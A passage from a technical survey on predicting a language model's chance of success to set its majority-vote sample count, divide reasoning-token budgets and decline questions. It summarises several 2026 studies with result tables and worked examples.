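A system can also use these predictions to choose how many answers to sample for a majority vote. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. A vote over five samples raises the chance of success to 68% if the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, but lowers it to 32% if the model is right only 40% of the time. Voting changes nothing if the model is always right or always wrong. A single sample can therefore be best for hopeless questions as well as easy ones.

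Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, predict this number directly, with a method called the latent budget predictor:

1. The input is the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer.
2. A small neural network for each layer estimates the smallest number of samples, up to 128, that gives the question its highest expected accuracy.
3. A weighted average combines the estimates, with more weight on layers that had smaller errors in validation.
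4. The model generates that many answers in parallel and takes a vote.

The table compares results for Qwen3-4B with a baseline that draws the same number of samples for every question. That number is the smallest that maximises accuracy on the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Peak memory | Time | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 20% | 45% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 17% | 56% | 54.5% | 54.6% |
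| GPQA (science) | 27% | 46% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 22% | 40% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Time falls less than memory use because generating 128 samples in parallel takes only two to three times as long as generating one. This is also why the rival methods, which sample in stages and stop once the answers agree, took longer than uniform sampling in 27 of 28 comparisons on this model.

The comparison with the uniform baseline favors the predictor, because gaining the last fraction of a point can require a very large number of samples. A stricter comparison would give every question the predictor's average number of samples. The labels also take a lot of computation, because estimating the best number of samples for one question requires generating 256 answers.

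Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, make a simpler choice between one sample and many. They train a linear probe on the easiest and hardest levels of MATH to estimate the probability that a question is hard. The probe's input is the activity of individual neurons at the last prompt token, using only neurons whose average activity differs between easy and hard problems. If the estimated probability is below the dataset's average, the model answers once. Otherwise it samples in groups of up to five until one answer has more than half the votes or it reaches 40 samples.

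Compared with always taking 40 samples, this method used between 25% (Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025) and 87% (Gemma3-4B on MATH-500) fewer samples. Accuracy changed by at most 3.3 points, which is one problem on AIME. The probe took 145 seconds to build and 0.59 seconds per question to run.

The method also beat other adaptive methods, but some of that advantage probably comes from its looser stopping rule. One of the others keeps sampling until it reaches 95% agreement, and another until it gets five identical answers. The threshold is a weakness because it depends on the other questions in the dataset. Even in a set of uniformly easy questions, some would score above average and get extra samples. Because the labels are human difficulty levels, the probe also doesn't directly estimate the model's own chance of success.

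### Dividing a token budget

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide a fixed number of reasoning tokens among a batch of questions. A small neural network uses the hidden state at layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to predict the chance of success on each question if reasoning stops after 16 tokens, 32 tokens, and so on up to 256. Every question starts with 16 tokens, and the scheduler repeatedly gives the next 16 to the question whose predicted chance of success would rise the most.

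They also tried a language model fine-tuned to label each question easy, medium or hard from its text, with a token budget for each label. The best gain on GSM8K was 7.9 points of accuracy over equal budgets, using the same number of tokens. The hidden-state version beat equal budgets only when the average budget was below about 96 to 128 tokens, and did worse above that. The text labels gave better results at every budget tested, although the classifier was right only 66% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "medium".

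Prediction errors are one reason for the hidden-state version's poor results, but the scheduler is also flawed because it considers only the gain from each question's next block. Suppose the chances of success after 16, 32 and 48 tokens are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 for one question and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75 for another. Each question has already received 16 tokens, and two blocks of 16 remain. The scheduler gives both blocks to the first question, because their gains of 0.30 and 0.10 exceed the 0.05 gain from the second question's next block. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.70, but it would be 0.95 if both blocks went to the second question.

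Collecting the labels took 100 reasoning traces per question. The budgets are far below what current reasoning models use, so these results are a poor guide to savings on long reasoning.

### Declining to answer

To decline questions, the operator sets a threshold and accepts only questions whose predicted probability of success is above it. The results to report are the share of questions declined and the accuracy on the rest. For example, among 100 questions with calibrated predictions, 40 have a predicted probability of 0.95, 30 have 0.80, 20 have 0.60 and 10 have 0.30. The model gets 38, 24, 12 and 3 of them right, respectively.

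| Threshold | Declined | Accuracy on accepted questions | Value at $\tau = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 82% | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 89% | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 95% | 0.10 |

The last column uses a formula from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

$$U_\tau = \text{share accepted} \times (\text{accuracy on accepted} - \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate at which answering breaks even. A value of 0.7 means that the loss from a wrong answer is 7/3 of the gain from a right one. With calibrated predictions, the best threshold is $\tau$, as the table shows. An operator with a fixed error limit instead looks for the lowest threshold that meets the limit, as in PredictaBoard's measure. This takes a lot of graded questions, because even 38 right out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%.

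In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, declining the 30% of answers with the lowest probe scores gave 92.6% accuracy on the rest, compared with 88.4% when the answers were ranked by surface features. The probe read the reasoning up to the final answer line, so a prediction from the prompt alone would probably do worse.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that flags risky questions before the main model answers, using text classification tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. The system flagged a question if a text classifier predicted that random examples would rarely lead to a right answer, or if none of the examples it tried looked good enough. It flagged only 2.2% of questions, and 88.3% of those were in the hardest group. But that group made up about 17% of the questions on average, so the flags missed most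 of it. A system that declined flagged questions would rarely decline one it could have answered, but it would still attempt most of the ones it would get wrong.

Distribution shift can make a threshold fail without any visible sign. Suppose the 100 questions come from a new subject and get the same scores as before, but the model's true success rates in the four groups are 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.7, the system still declines 30% of the questions, but accuracy on the rest falls from 89% to 71%, and the value of answering drops almost to zero. If the new subject instead lowers every score by 0.2 without affecting the model's answers, the system declines 60% of the questions, including thirty more that the model would get right 80% of the time. The operator would notice the jump in declined questions, but would have to grade a sample of accepted answers to find the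 fall in accuracy.
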